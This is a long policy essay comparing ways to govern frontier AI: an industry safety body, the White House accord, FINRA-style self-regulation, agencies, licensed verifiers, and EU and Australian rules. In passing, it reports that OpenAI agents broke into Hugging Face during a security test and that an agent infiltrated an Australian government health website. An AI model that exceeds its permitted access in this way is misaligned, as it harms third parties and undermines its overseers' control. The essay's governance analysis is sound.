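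The rest comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, including the name, the plan to do without government oversight, the proposed tasks, the list of possible leaders and the launch date. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gives that date as the end of 2026 or early 2027. An earlier report, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, dates the talks to before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. As of 4 December, news coverage showed no reliable sign that SAFA had launched or chosen a chief executive.

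The working group would give SAFA four main tasks. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, decide what qualifications outside auditors need, and turn the companies' past safety promises into verifiable standards.

An industry body may be most useful for turning vague safety promises into specific standards. A promise to test a model thoroughly before release could mean three days of work or three months, and a company could consider it kept either way. If a standard lists the tests and the minimum access a tester must have, an outsider can tell whether the company kept its promise. Commitments to report incidents can be vague in the same way. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, during a security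 test. A shared rule could settle how soon a developer must report such an event, to whom, and in how much detail.

The group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models, and want to add to the tests it already runs. How the two would divide the work is unsettled. Whether SAFA does its own testing probably also affects the timetable. A small staff could write standards and certify auditors fairly quickly, but testing frontier models requires expensive engineers, a lot of computing power and enough security for companies to trust SAFA with unreleased systems.

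People from both parties are under discussion for chief executive, chair and other senior posts. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Prothom Alo reports that the companies have contacted both about the chief executive job. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg are also on the list, though 李 says the group has not formally approached everyone on it.

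The candidates for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, but both would have conflicts of interest to manage. SAFA would set the qualifications for organisations like Barnes's, and Christiano has a tie to a founding company.

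Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached a capability threshold, which SAFA would set. The founders would therefore have a large say in which of their competitors needed evaluating, before those competitors had any say in the rules. Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel".

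### What the Frontier Model Forum can and cannot do

The industry already has a safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Other large developers joined later. The Forum has published technical reports on assessing dangerous capabilities and has set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

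The Frontier Model Forum's work is useful and shows that competitors can cooperate on safety without a statute. But the Forum can't make a company join, make a member run a particular test, or delay a release. It has no penalties for a member that ignores its reports. xAI stayed out and could still sell its models.

李 describes SAFA as a more powerful version of the Forum that could take a direct part in testing. That may be the intention, but Stan notes that nobody has specified its enforcement powers. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. SAFA would add certified auditors and a checkable version of the companies' promises. If it has neither, it will be hard to explain why the Forum couldn't have done the job.

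### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump and executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft, a founder of the Forum, did not sign. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had reportedly helped to stall the draft order, did, and Zuckerberg called the commitments "a significant positive step". They presumably found it easier to accept a document that didn't provide for a regulator.

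The Western Journal, a conservative news site, quotes much of the accord in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under the accord, each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. An internal team should make sure the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

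The accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. It also doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. Two companies could therefore both comply while hiring different auditors and asking them different questions.

The internal team is useful only to the extent that it can report bad news freely. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Their account suggests why an outside auditor would want to interview staff as well as read the team's reports, though it doesn't establish why the researchers lost their jobs.

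Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a newsletter from a research non-profit, finds that the four commitments go little further than what the companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would give embedded outside evaluators access like an employee's. According to the newsletter, the companies' separate agreement to meet regularly to set standards and best practices may matter more, because antitrust law might otherwise discourage such meetings. The meetings could address many of the same issues as SAFA, with Meta and xAI taking part. It is unclear how the two efforts would fit together.

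On 3 December, the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to several deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement on the meeting. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place, and each "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance.

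The companies also agreed to announce by the end of December how they would introduce technical controls on their models' alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended. In the statement, as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies commit to "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls by that date, so the controls themselves can come later.

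Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor if the company names the auditor. The January commitment is harder to judge because the standards are internal. Each of the six companies could adopt a different set, and the quoted commitments don't require them to publish any. Still, the dates are an improvement on the September text, and they came about two months after the signing, faster than FINRA usually gets a contested rule through the SEC.

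The government's next move may come at about the same time. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If the 120 days run from 4 October, when Trump announced the group, the report is due on 1 February, the day after the companies' January deadline.

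The new accord has a fairly recent precedent. In July 2023 the Biden administration published voluntary safety commitments, which 16 companies eventually joined. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all 16 whether they would stick to them, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop also cites a review by MIT Technology Review, which had found some progress on security and on red-teaming, in which companies have their own testers attack their systems. More work remained on public reporting of what the systems could do and on ways for outsiders to report problems, both of which would have let other people check on the companies. The new accord at least asks for an outside auditor, but it also depends on the companies' goodwill.

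### Standards first, law later

The argument for starting now is strongest if SAFA is a first step towards legislation. Congress could build on working stock exchanges in 1934, and the nuclear operators set up INPO without waiting for a statute. If SAFA opened in early 2027, it could find out which tests give consistent results, what they cost, and which incident reports people read. Congress could then make the successful rules compulsory, which is safer than writing untested ones into a statute. The accord allows for this: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

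Voluntary promises may also carry some legal weight in the meantime. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the accord partly on the ground that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, could punish a company that broke a public commitment. It adds that auditors' findings would help courts tell recklessness from an accident. It also supports letting companies choose their auditors without a government licence, though that freedom lets a company look for a lenient auditor. SAFA's qualifications for auditors might reduce that risk.

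SAFA could also make the FTC route more effective. It is difficult to prove that a company has broken a promise to have "robust" controls, and much easier to prove that it skipped a test on a published list. But the FTC would be policing honesty, so it couldn't object that a standard was too low. If a company had never made a promise, or had withdrawn it in time, the FTC would have no broken promise to act on. Anthropic has already dropped one safety guarantee when its competitors didn't follow.

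David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that letting AI companies police themselves is "no substitute for hard law". He pointed out that generations of models are now only weeks apart. That is a good reason to want standards soon, and not to rely on a company's willingness to hold back a model when a rival is about to release one.

Suppose a SAFA member gets a bad result from an outside tester a week before a planned launch. The tester would have known from SAFA's standards what to look for, and SAFA's reporting rules might cover any harm that followed, but SAFA has no reported power to stop the launch. It could perhaps expel the developer, but unlike an expelled broker, the developer could keep selling its product. SAFA would need something like the pressure that INPO's members feel from their insurer and from one another, and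 none has been reported.

A later law could fill that gap, but the first stage also affects what the law would contain. The blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that if Congress codified the accord, the six signatories would have written the rules in advance and shown that they already complied. Smaller companies and open-weight developers would then have to pay for safety teams and audits that the large companies already have. The post treats this as the accord's main value to the companies, which is a guess about motive. The problem arises whatever their motive, because companies naturally write standards around what they already do.

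A voluntary body that works fairly well could also make a law seem less urgent. Congress took more than forty years to make membership of NASD, FINRA's predecessor, compulsory. During that time, NASD had a government supervisor and could attract members with trade discounts. SAFA would start with neither, so its founders' case depends much more on Congress acting soon.

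## The case for a government regulator and for licensed independent verifiers

If Congress does act, it could give the job to a government agency, or to government-licensed private verifiers that the developers don't run, rather than build on SAFA or any other body of developers. In both cases the companies would lose their seats on the board that sets their rules.

### The argument for an agency

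The history of finance also supplies arguments against relying on an SRO. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) accepts that an SRO could help regulate AI but says it can never do the whole job. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. In *Fear Itself*, from the same institute, Wilkins (2026) rejects self-regulation more firmly and wants workers and civil society to have a say in how government oversees AI.

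An episode from 2008 supports Steele, although it involved voluntary supervision by a public agency. The industry's SROs regulated the big investment banks' brokerage arms but not the whole groups. In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise whole groups that opted in, and the five largest did. By the end of September 2008 Lehman Brothers had failed, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had found buyers, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman closed the programme, saying that voluntary regulation did not work. A body of AI developers could similarly miss risks that build up outside its members, and Hassabis's first stage would also let companies decide whether to submit to the body's oversight.

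The US government already holds back models without a law written for that purpose. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. Thomas wrote in Lawfare in July that even the government apparently didn't think this improvised approach was working.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, treat the export-control order against Anthropic as a symptom of what they call "regulatory debt", which builds up when government keeps stretching laws meant for other industries instead of passing new ones. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. They think rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but would leave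 out the markets those developers rely on. Developers train models on cloud computers with data from the web and data brokers, and they reach the public through search engines, browsers and app stores.

An SRO would be badly placed to deal with competition in those markets, because it would be judging the market power of its own members. But an agency with such a wide remit would face more opposition in Congress, which hasn't yet passed even a narrow law on frontier safety.

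Some developers want a public regulator too. Anthropic and OpenAI published federal frameworks in June, the same month as Google's white paper. The agency Amodei wants would require much more of the government than the veto Google proposes it have over a private body's rules. Anthropic can help set up SAFA and ask for an agency without contradiction, provided it treats SAFA as a stopgap.

Persuasion's *We Need an AI Regulator* warns that technical change would overtake detailed rules in a statute almost immediately, which is an argument for giving the agency broad discretion. American courts have become less willing to accept such discretion. *Governing AI Without Agencies* points out that companies can challenge new rules as soon as the rules cause concrete harm, and that judges mostly no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its statute. The article therefore expects much near-term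 governance to come from self-regulation. Congress could reduce the problem by spelling out the agency's powers, such as demanding documents or ordering a withdrawal, and leaving only the choice of tests to the agency. An SRO's supervisor would need similar protection, since companies could sue it as well.

### Europe and Australia

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to sell it in Europe has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 with comments from companies and others. It doesn't need anyone's approval to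 release the model.

If the Commission's AI Office suspects a problem, it can demand documents and test the model itself or appoint outside experts to test it, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then tell the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, about eight times what FINRA collected in fines from all its members in 2025.

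A public regulator can therefore have real powers over these companies without owning the tests or writing every detail of the standard. But the Commission mostly acts after a product is released, when a recall may come too late to prevent the irreversible harms that worry Thomas.

Australia announced its plan on 10 November 2026, on the same day that it released the recommendations of a review of how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. They would have to:

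- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond as standards change

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the technical expertise.

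The government hasn't published a bill or said which companies the law will cover, what an independent evaluation will involve, how large the penalties will be or when the duties will begin. The announcement also doesn't mention a power to stop a release.

A company that reports its own mistakes to a regulator with the power to punish gives it evidence against the company, a problem that both the review and a parliamentary committee raised. The committee recommended expanding "limited use protections", which restrict how the government can use voluntarily disclosed information in enforcement. The government has agreed to explore something similar for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities but, as Piper Alderman notes, hasn't said whether the protections will be in the law. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, avoids the problem by keeping its findings confidential and leaving punishment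 to others. A public regulator could copy part of this by promising not to base fines on prompt, honest reports.

### Keeping the developers' money away from the standard

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), three former government and policy specialists at American think tanks, would accept a FINRA-style body reporting to the SEC, but on conditions that would take much of the control away from developers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before 2008. The three also doubt that a public majority on the board is enough, because the public members' interests can shift over time.

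The proposal's main remedy is to separate three jobs that an SRO would combine. A body that takes no money from AI companies would define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, so that different evaluators could compare results. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. One suggested pairing is RAND, a research organisation that can handle classified work, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

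The companies would also have to jointly commit money and model access for several years at a time, including access to models they use only internally. Today a company grants access release by release under a non-disclosure agreement, so an evaluator that expects to need access again soon has a reason to soften its criticism.

Nguyen and colleagues pay more attention to secrecy than the SRO proposals do. A body that tests every unreleased American model would be a prime target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. Nguyen and colleagues would let a small group in the intelligence community, with security clearances, use information about threats to help improve the tests, but not let it write them. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. They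 would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, because regulators in Brussels or Tokyo have little reason to trust an American body that industry pays for.

The plan doesn't say where neutral funding would come from. Congress is the obvious source, but its funding of CAISI doesn't inspire confidence. The proposal would make the evaluators' findings more credible, but it also doesn't say who would stop a release if they found something alarming.

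### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that government license private regulators and require companies to hire them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements, and that self-regulation doesn't hold companies accountable to the public. Hadfield and Clark (2026) have since published the proposal in a law journal.

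Government first decides what results it wants. For self-driving cars, that could be a maximum number of serious accidents per million miles. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those results. Every company the law covers must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements and checks that its clients meet them. Government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short. Competition should reward whoever finds the cheapest way to deliver the required safety.

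This works best when failures are common enough to count. Suppose one private regulator holds the yearly chance of a catastrophe among its clients to 0.1 per cent, while a laxer one allows 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99 per cent with the strict regulator, and
0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent with the lax one.

Ten years without a catastrophe would give the government very little evidence of whether a private regulator it had licensed was strict or lax. A lax regulator would probably be cheaper for AI companies to satisfy and would win clients. For catastrophic risks, the government would therefore have to judge private regulators by something other than their record, such as whether their tests detect dangerous abilities that the government already knows a model has.

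### A liability shield for developers that join

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has proposed a voluntary system that he calls private governance. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. A developer that opted in would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but generally not the developer.

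In the system Thomas describes, one member's safety lapse can lead the government to decertify the whole body, and every member then loses its shield from lawsuits. Developers therefore have a reason to choose a strict body and to watch one another. The threat of decertification is less credible if a single body certifies most of the industry, because punishing one careless company would expose several careful ones to lawsuits.

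An article in The Dispatch objects that private governance moves the important work away from courts and legislatures, leaving the law only to push developers towards private bodies. The incentive to join, which is protection from liability, is also hard to get right. If courts rarely hold developers liable for misuse, the protection is worth little and few companies will join. If they often do, companies will join, but victims will lose claims they could have won. And since a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay, the protection is worth less to the company than the harm it covers.

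### What California signed, and Illinois's audits

California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's idea but later moved far from it. Under the 2025 version, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025), the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms to set standards and certify models. That version would also have shielded developers from some lawsuits. By January 2026 the bill would instead have set up a state commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, argues in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that private expertise can close the technical gap in regulation but only government can supply democratic legitimacy.

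Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, after the Senate passed the final text 37–0. That text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits both the commission and the shield. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out, by 1 January 2028, how auditors can apply to become "independent verification organizations" and when they should lose that status.

An applicant must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it would assess. A verifier may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, starting no sooner than 12 months after the agency designates it. If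 the agency uses all the time it is allowed, the first reports won't arrive until 2029.

The law expressly leaves developers free not to hire a verifier, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Hiring a verifier gives a developer no immunity. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court can treat an audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive. A good audit could still help a developer show that it took care, which is some incentive to get one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

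Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, so a developer can't avoid scrutiny by declining to hire an auditor. However, a developer that releases a new model every few weeks could release many between audits. An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. Nguyen and colleagues also favour certifying processes, along with continuous monitoring, because models change too quickly for a single test result to stay valid.

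### Who would do what

| | Sets the standard | Checks | Pays | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The AI Act, with a code drafted by independent experts | Developers, then the Commission's AI Office | Developers for their own tests, the EU for the AI Office | The Commission, usually after release |
| Australia's plan | Government | Independent evaluators, with a new regulator enforcing | Not announced | Not announced |
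| Nguyen and colleagues | A body with no AI company money | Public-interest institutions | Industry for shared tools, others for the standard | Not specified |
| Regulatory markets | Government sets results, private regulators set methods | A licensed private regulator | The developer, as a customer | The private regulator, by refusing approval |
| Ball's private governance | An authorised private body | The same body | Presumably the developers that join | No one, though a developer can lose its shield |
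| California's SB 813 | The verifier, within the state's criteria | The verifier | The developer that hires it | No one |

### Do these designs turn into an SRO?

Thomas claims that the rival proposals look more like a supervised SRO as they become more detailed. He is right that they all combine private expertise with public authority. But in an SRO the regulated companies help to write the rules and choose at least part of the board, and none of these designs requires that.

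He argues that in a regulatory market, government can't tell whether private auditors produce valid results unless it develops and runs its own tests. He thinks this would duplicate the auditors' work, and that an SRO could do the audits itself or give outside auditors procedural rules that are easier to verify. But government doesn't have to repeat every test. If a verifier cut corners on five of its ten evaluations in a year, and officials repeated two of the ten at random, they would have a 78 per cent chance of picking at least one of the bad ones. They would still need people who could run a frontier evaluation, but a supervisor checking the quality of an SRO's own tests would need them too.

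Thomas argues that a private governance body with only a few members exerts too little peer pressure, so government would have to set a minimum membership. He says this "effectively creates an SRO" that lacks only the legal framework, agency oversight and public rulemaking. Those are large omissions, since he distinguishes FINRA from voluntary self-regulation partly by its statutory powers and government oversight. A minimum membership also would not determine who runs the body.

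American accounting shows that a private regulator under government supervision need not become an SRO. The firms that audit public companies used to review one another's work. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body under the SEC that inspects those firms and can punish them. The law allows only two of the board's five members to be accountants, and the firms it inspects don't elect any of them. Congress could set up a similar board to inspect AI verifiers.

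Thomas wrote about SB 813 in April, when it still had a commission and offered liability benefits. He objected that AI companies had no direct role in setting standards. The signed law requires the state to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies can give their views but can't vote. He also objected that a voluntary scheme can't stop companies from competing on speed at the expense of safety. That objection is stronger now that the bill has lost its main incentive for companies to take part.

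He also cites the EU's AI Act, which he says delegates technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants. That fairly describes how Europe develops standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software. But independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, and the Commission can test a model itself.

Thomas's argument about knowledge is the better one, because an SRO involves engineers who have trained frontier models in the rule-making from the start. An agency or a verifier could borrow engineers from the companies or hire former employees, but it would probably learn about new techniques later than an SRO would.

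An SRO also avoids a problem with letting companies choose their verifier. A developer that dislikes its verifier's conclusions can hire another one next year, whereas a broker that dislikes FINRA has no alternative. Developers would influence an SRO through its board and a verifier through its contract. A public body could remove the contractual influence by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common fund. The European Commission can already appoint its own experts to test a model, and Thomas's proposed levy on computing power could pay for the same kind of testing in the United States.

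## The case against any central gatekeeper

Meta and Nvidia would leave the decision to release a model with the company that built it. The Cato Institute distrusts a single powerful body because it thinks one modelled on FINRA would turn into a slow federal agency. Some conservatives have wanted to abolish FINRA itself for years.

### Each company answers for its own products

Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's position on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down together. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He argued that customers won't use an AI agent that ignores their instructions, and that a company whose model causes harm faces "significant liability". His example was Meta's own agent, Muse, which the company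 held back for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same.

Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg called independent evaluators best practice and said there should be more of them and more variety among them. Presumably each company would still decide what to do about the evaluators' findings.

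Jensen Huang of Nvidia goes further. On the same day, he told a conference that AI needs no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He sees safety as an engineering problem, and thinks companies should hold back products they doubt are safe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He has also said that laboratories that can't control their systems should shut down (TechSpot, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down*). That is a harsher penalty than any SRO proposal contains, but without new laws the laboratory itself would presumably decide whether it had lost control.

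Companies have a market incentive to prevent harms that their customers suffer, because someone whose agent leaks their email will switch to another. The incentive is much weaker when the customer gets exactly what they asked for and someone else suffers, as in a cyberattack. Those are the harms that Thomas wants an SRO to prevent. Liability adds some incentive, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Customers also can't punish failures they never see, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test that had nothing to do with any customer.

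Zuckerberg and Huang also shaped the White House accord. Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner. NDTV's summary of that report, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), says he was talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win their support. The accord fits the two men's view well because it makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), though the signatories also agreed to set standards together.

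Meta's position is less absolute than some reports suggest. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the company thinks no private or public entity should govern AI. But in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August, Zuckerberg calls government policy necessary. He also says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models and to review each release against them. He adds that an industry-wide version "would be helpful", but doesn't say who would run it. A board that did this for the whole industry would look a lot like the body Hassabis wants.

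Zuckerberg's real objection seems to be to delay. He opposes a fixed review period for every model because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign developers get ahead. He does propose that developers give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so officials would see a model earlier than under Hassabis's plan. He also proposes that developers lend the government engineers to help secure critical systems.

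### Publishing weights to spread power

In his essay, Zuckerberg argues that AI is safest when no one has much more of it than anyone else. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are now. He reasons the same way about hacking. A single owner of a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the tool, they would use it to find and fix the holes in their own systems.

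Publishing weights is one way to spread that power. Zuckerberg calls open source "a positive and important force for empowering people and preventing centralization". Meta released the weights of its new model Muse Glimmer and promised to do the same for a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

Publication also helps research. Anyone with the weights can study how a model works inside, which a customer of a closed model can't, and can build on it without permission. Zuckerberg points out that widely used open-source software has become more secure because more people look for its flaws. He also points out that Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident. Biohub, the scientific project he started with his wife, has published models of cells and proteins that other scientists use to design drugs.

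Businesses also benefit from open models. The software company Salesforce retrained one of Nvidia's on its own systems to make a customer-service model, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026). At the event the article covered, Huang said open models had gone from about 30 per cent of adoption at the start of 2025 to about 70 per cent. It isn't clear what he was measuring, and Nvidia benefits when more companies run their own models.

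If a body had to approve every model before publication, each refusal would affect the developer and also deprive many researchers and companies of a model they might have built on.

The balance-of-power argument works best when defenders can act as fast as attackers. A company can patch software within hours, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Zuckerberg himself is less confident about biology. He wants tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments, and says that if harmful examples emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy". That plan is risky if the first example could be a catastrophe, particularly since nobody can recall model weights once they are published.

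Open weights also spread power only to a limited extent, because running a large model takes a lot of computing power. Zuckerberg expects defenders to win partly because they will have more computing power than criminals. Whoever owns the data centres, including Meta, therefore keeps a great deal of power.

### Why Cato would not copy FINRA

The Cato Institute sees advantages in the FINRA model. Technical experts would do the testing and could update their methods quickly, while a federal agency would make the final decision on whether a developer could release a model. But it worries that this division of labour won't last. The more power a private body has over companies, the more government control it needs, partly for constitutional reasons. More control brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

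Cato also objects to giving one organisation so many jobs. An AI version of FINRA might write the tests, accredit auditors, inspect developers, judge disputes, impose fines and suspend releases. A company could lose billions of dollars and years of research because of one decision.

Under one alternative, Congress would charter several "mini-FINRAs", each specialising in one kind of risk and answering to an agency that already deals with it. The body for cyber risks might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Evaluators would compete to develop better tests, and the agency would step in if an evaluator repeatedly missed serious risks. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard of testing for all of them.

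Coercive decisions, such as fining a developer or keeping a model off the market, would stay with a federal agency or take effect only after prompt independent review. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews. It could also decide whether a developer may deploy a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

Cato accepts that government may sometimes block a model. Its plan would suit specialised models, since a model that designs proteins wouldn't have to pass irrelevant tests of hacking skill. But a general-purpose model can both design proteins and hack, so its developer would have to satisfy at least two bodies under two agencies and wait for the slower one. It's unclear which agency would handle a model that escapes from its test environment. The plan also still relies on one central body, CAISI, to draw the line for everybody, and CAISI is short of money.

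The Cato Institute defends the White House accord but warns that it sets no limits on what the government can do to a developer. Officials could still use tools such as export controls with little need to justify themselves. The government froze Anthropic's models in June without any new law, which is a problem for Huang's position because developers with no official gatekeeper may still face an unpredictable one.

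### Abolishing the originals

The conservative case against financial SROs predates the AI debate and has become more radical. In *Reforming FINRA*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Burton (2017) complained that FINRA was neither a true SRO nor a government agency and was largely unaccountable to either the industry or the public. He recommended reforms. *The Fifth Branch of Government Needs To Go*, a Heritage Foundation article published in the Washington Examiner in September 2025, argues for abolishing SROs. It describes them as private organisations with delegated powers to regulate and tax, but without the due process and transparency that people expect from government.

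Project 2025, Heritage's blueprint for the Trump presidency, also called for abolishing FINRA. According to InvestmentNews' *Is FINRA on the ropes?*, the blueprint described both FINRA and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as "ineffective, costly, opaque". Accountants hold only a minority of seats on the accounting board, so an AI regulator that the industry doesn't run probably wouldn't satisfy these critics either.

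Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman, points out that FINRA is exempt from freedom of information law and from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules (quoted in InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure*). He also objects that Congress doesn't control FINRA's budget, which Thomas counts as an advantage.

*When Financial Industry Regulators Are Judge, Prosecutor, and Beneficiary* (Black, 2025) compares FINRA's enforcement to a trial in which the judge works for the prosecutor, who then keeps the fine. FINRA does employ its own hearing officers, but it doesn't count on income from fines when it sets its budget, and a firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

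FINRA has critics in both parties. *Dem Lawmaker Questions If Finra Should Be Folded into SEC* (Longo, 2026) reports that Brad Sherman, the top Democrat on the House subcommittee for capital markets, asked at a March 2026 hearing whether FINRA should become part of the SEC. Members of Congress are considering a bill that would move FINRA's rulemaking, examination and enforcement to the SEC, though The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that experts question whether the SEC has the resources.

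If that bill passed, brokers would still have a gatekeeper, but it would be a public one. Applied to AI, the abolitionists' argument supports an agency like the one Amodei wants at least as much as it supports leaving developers alone. It also creates a political problem for Google and Hassabis, who need Congress to copy an institution that some members of Congress want to close.

### A fixed cost and a movable line

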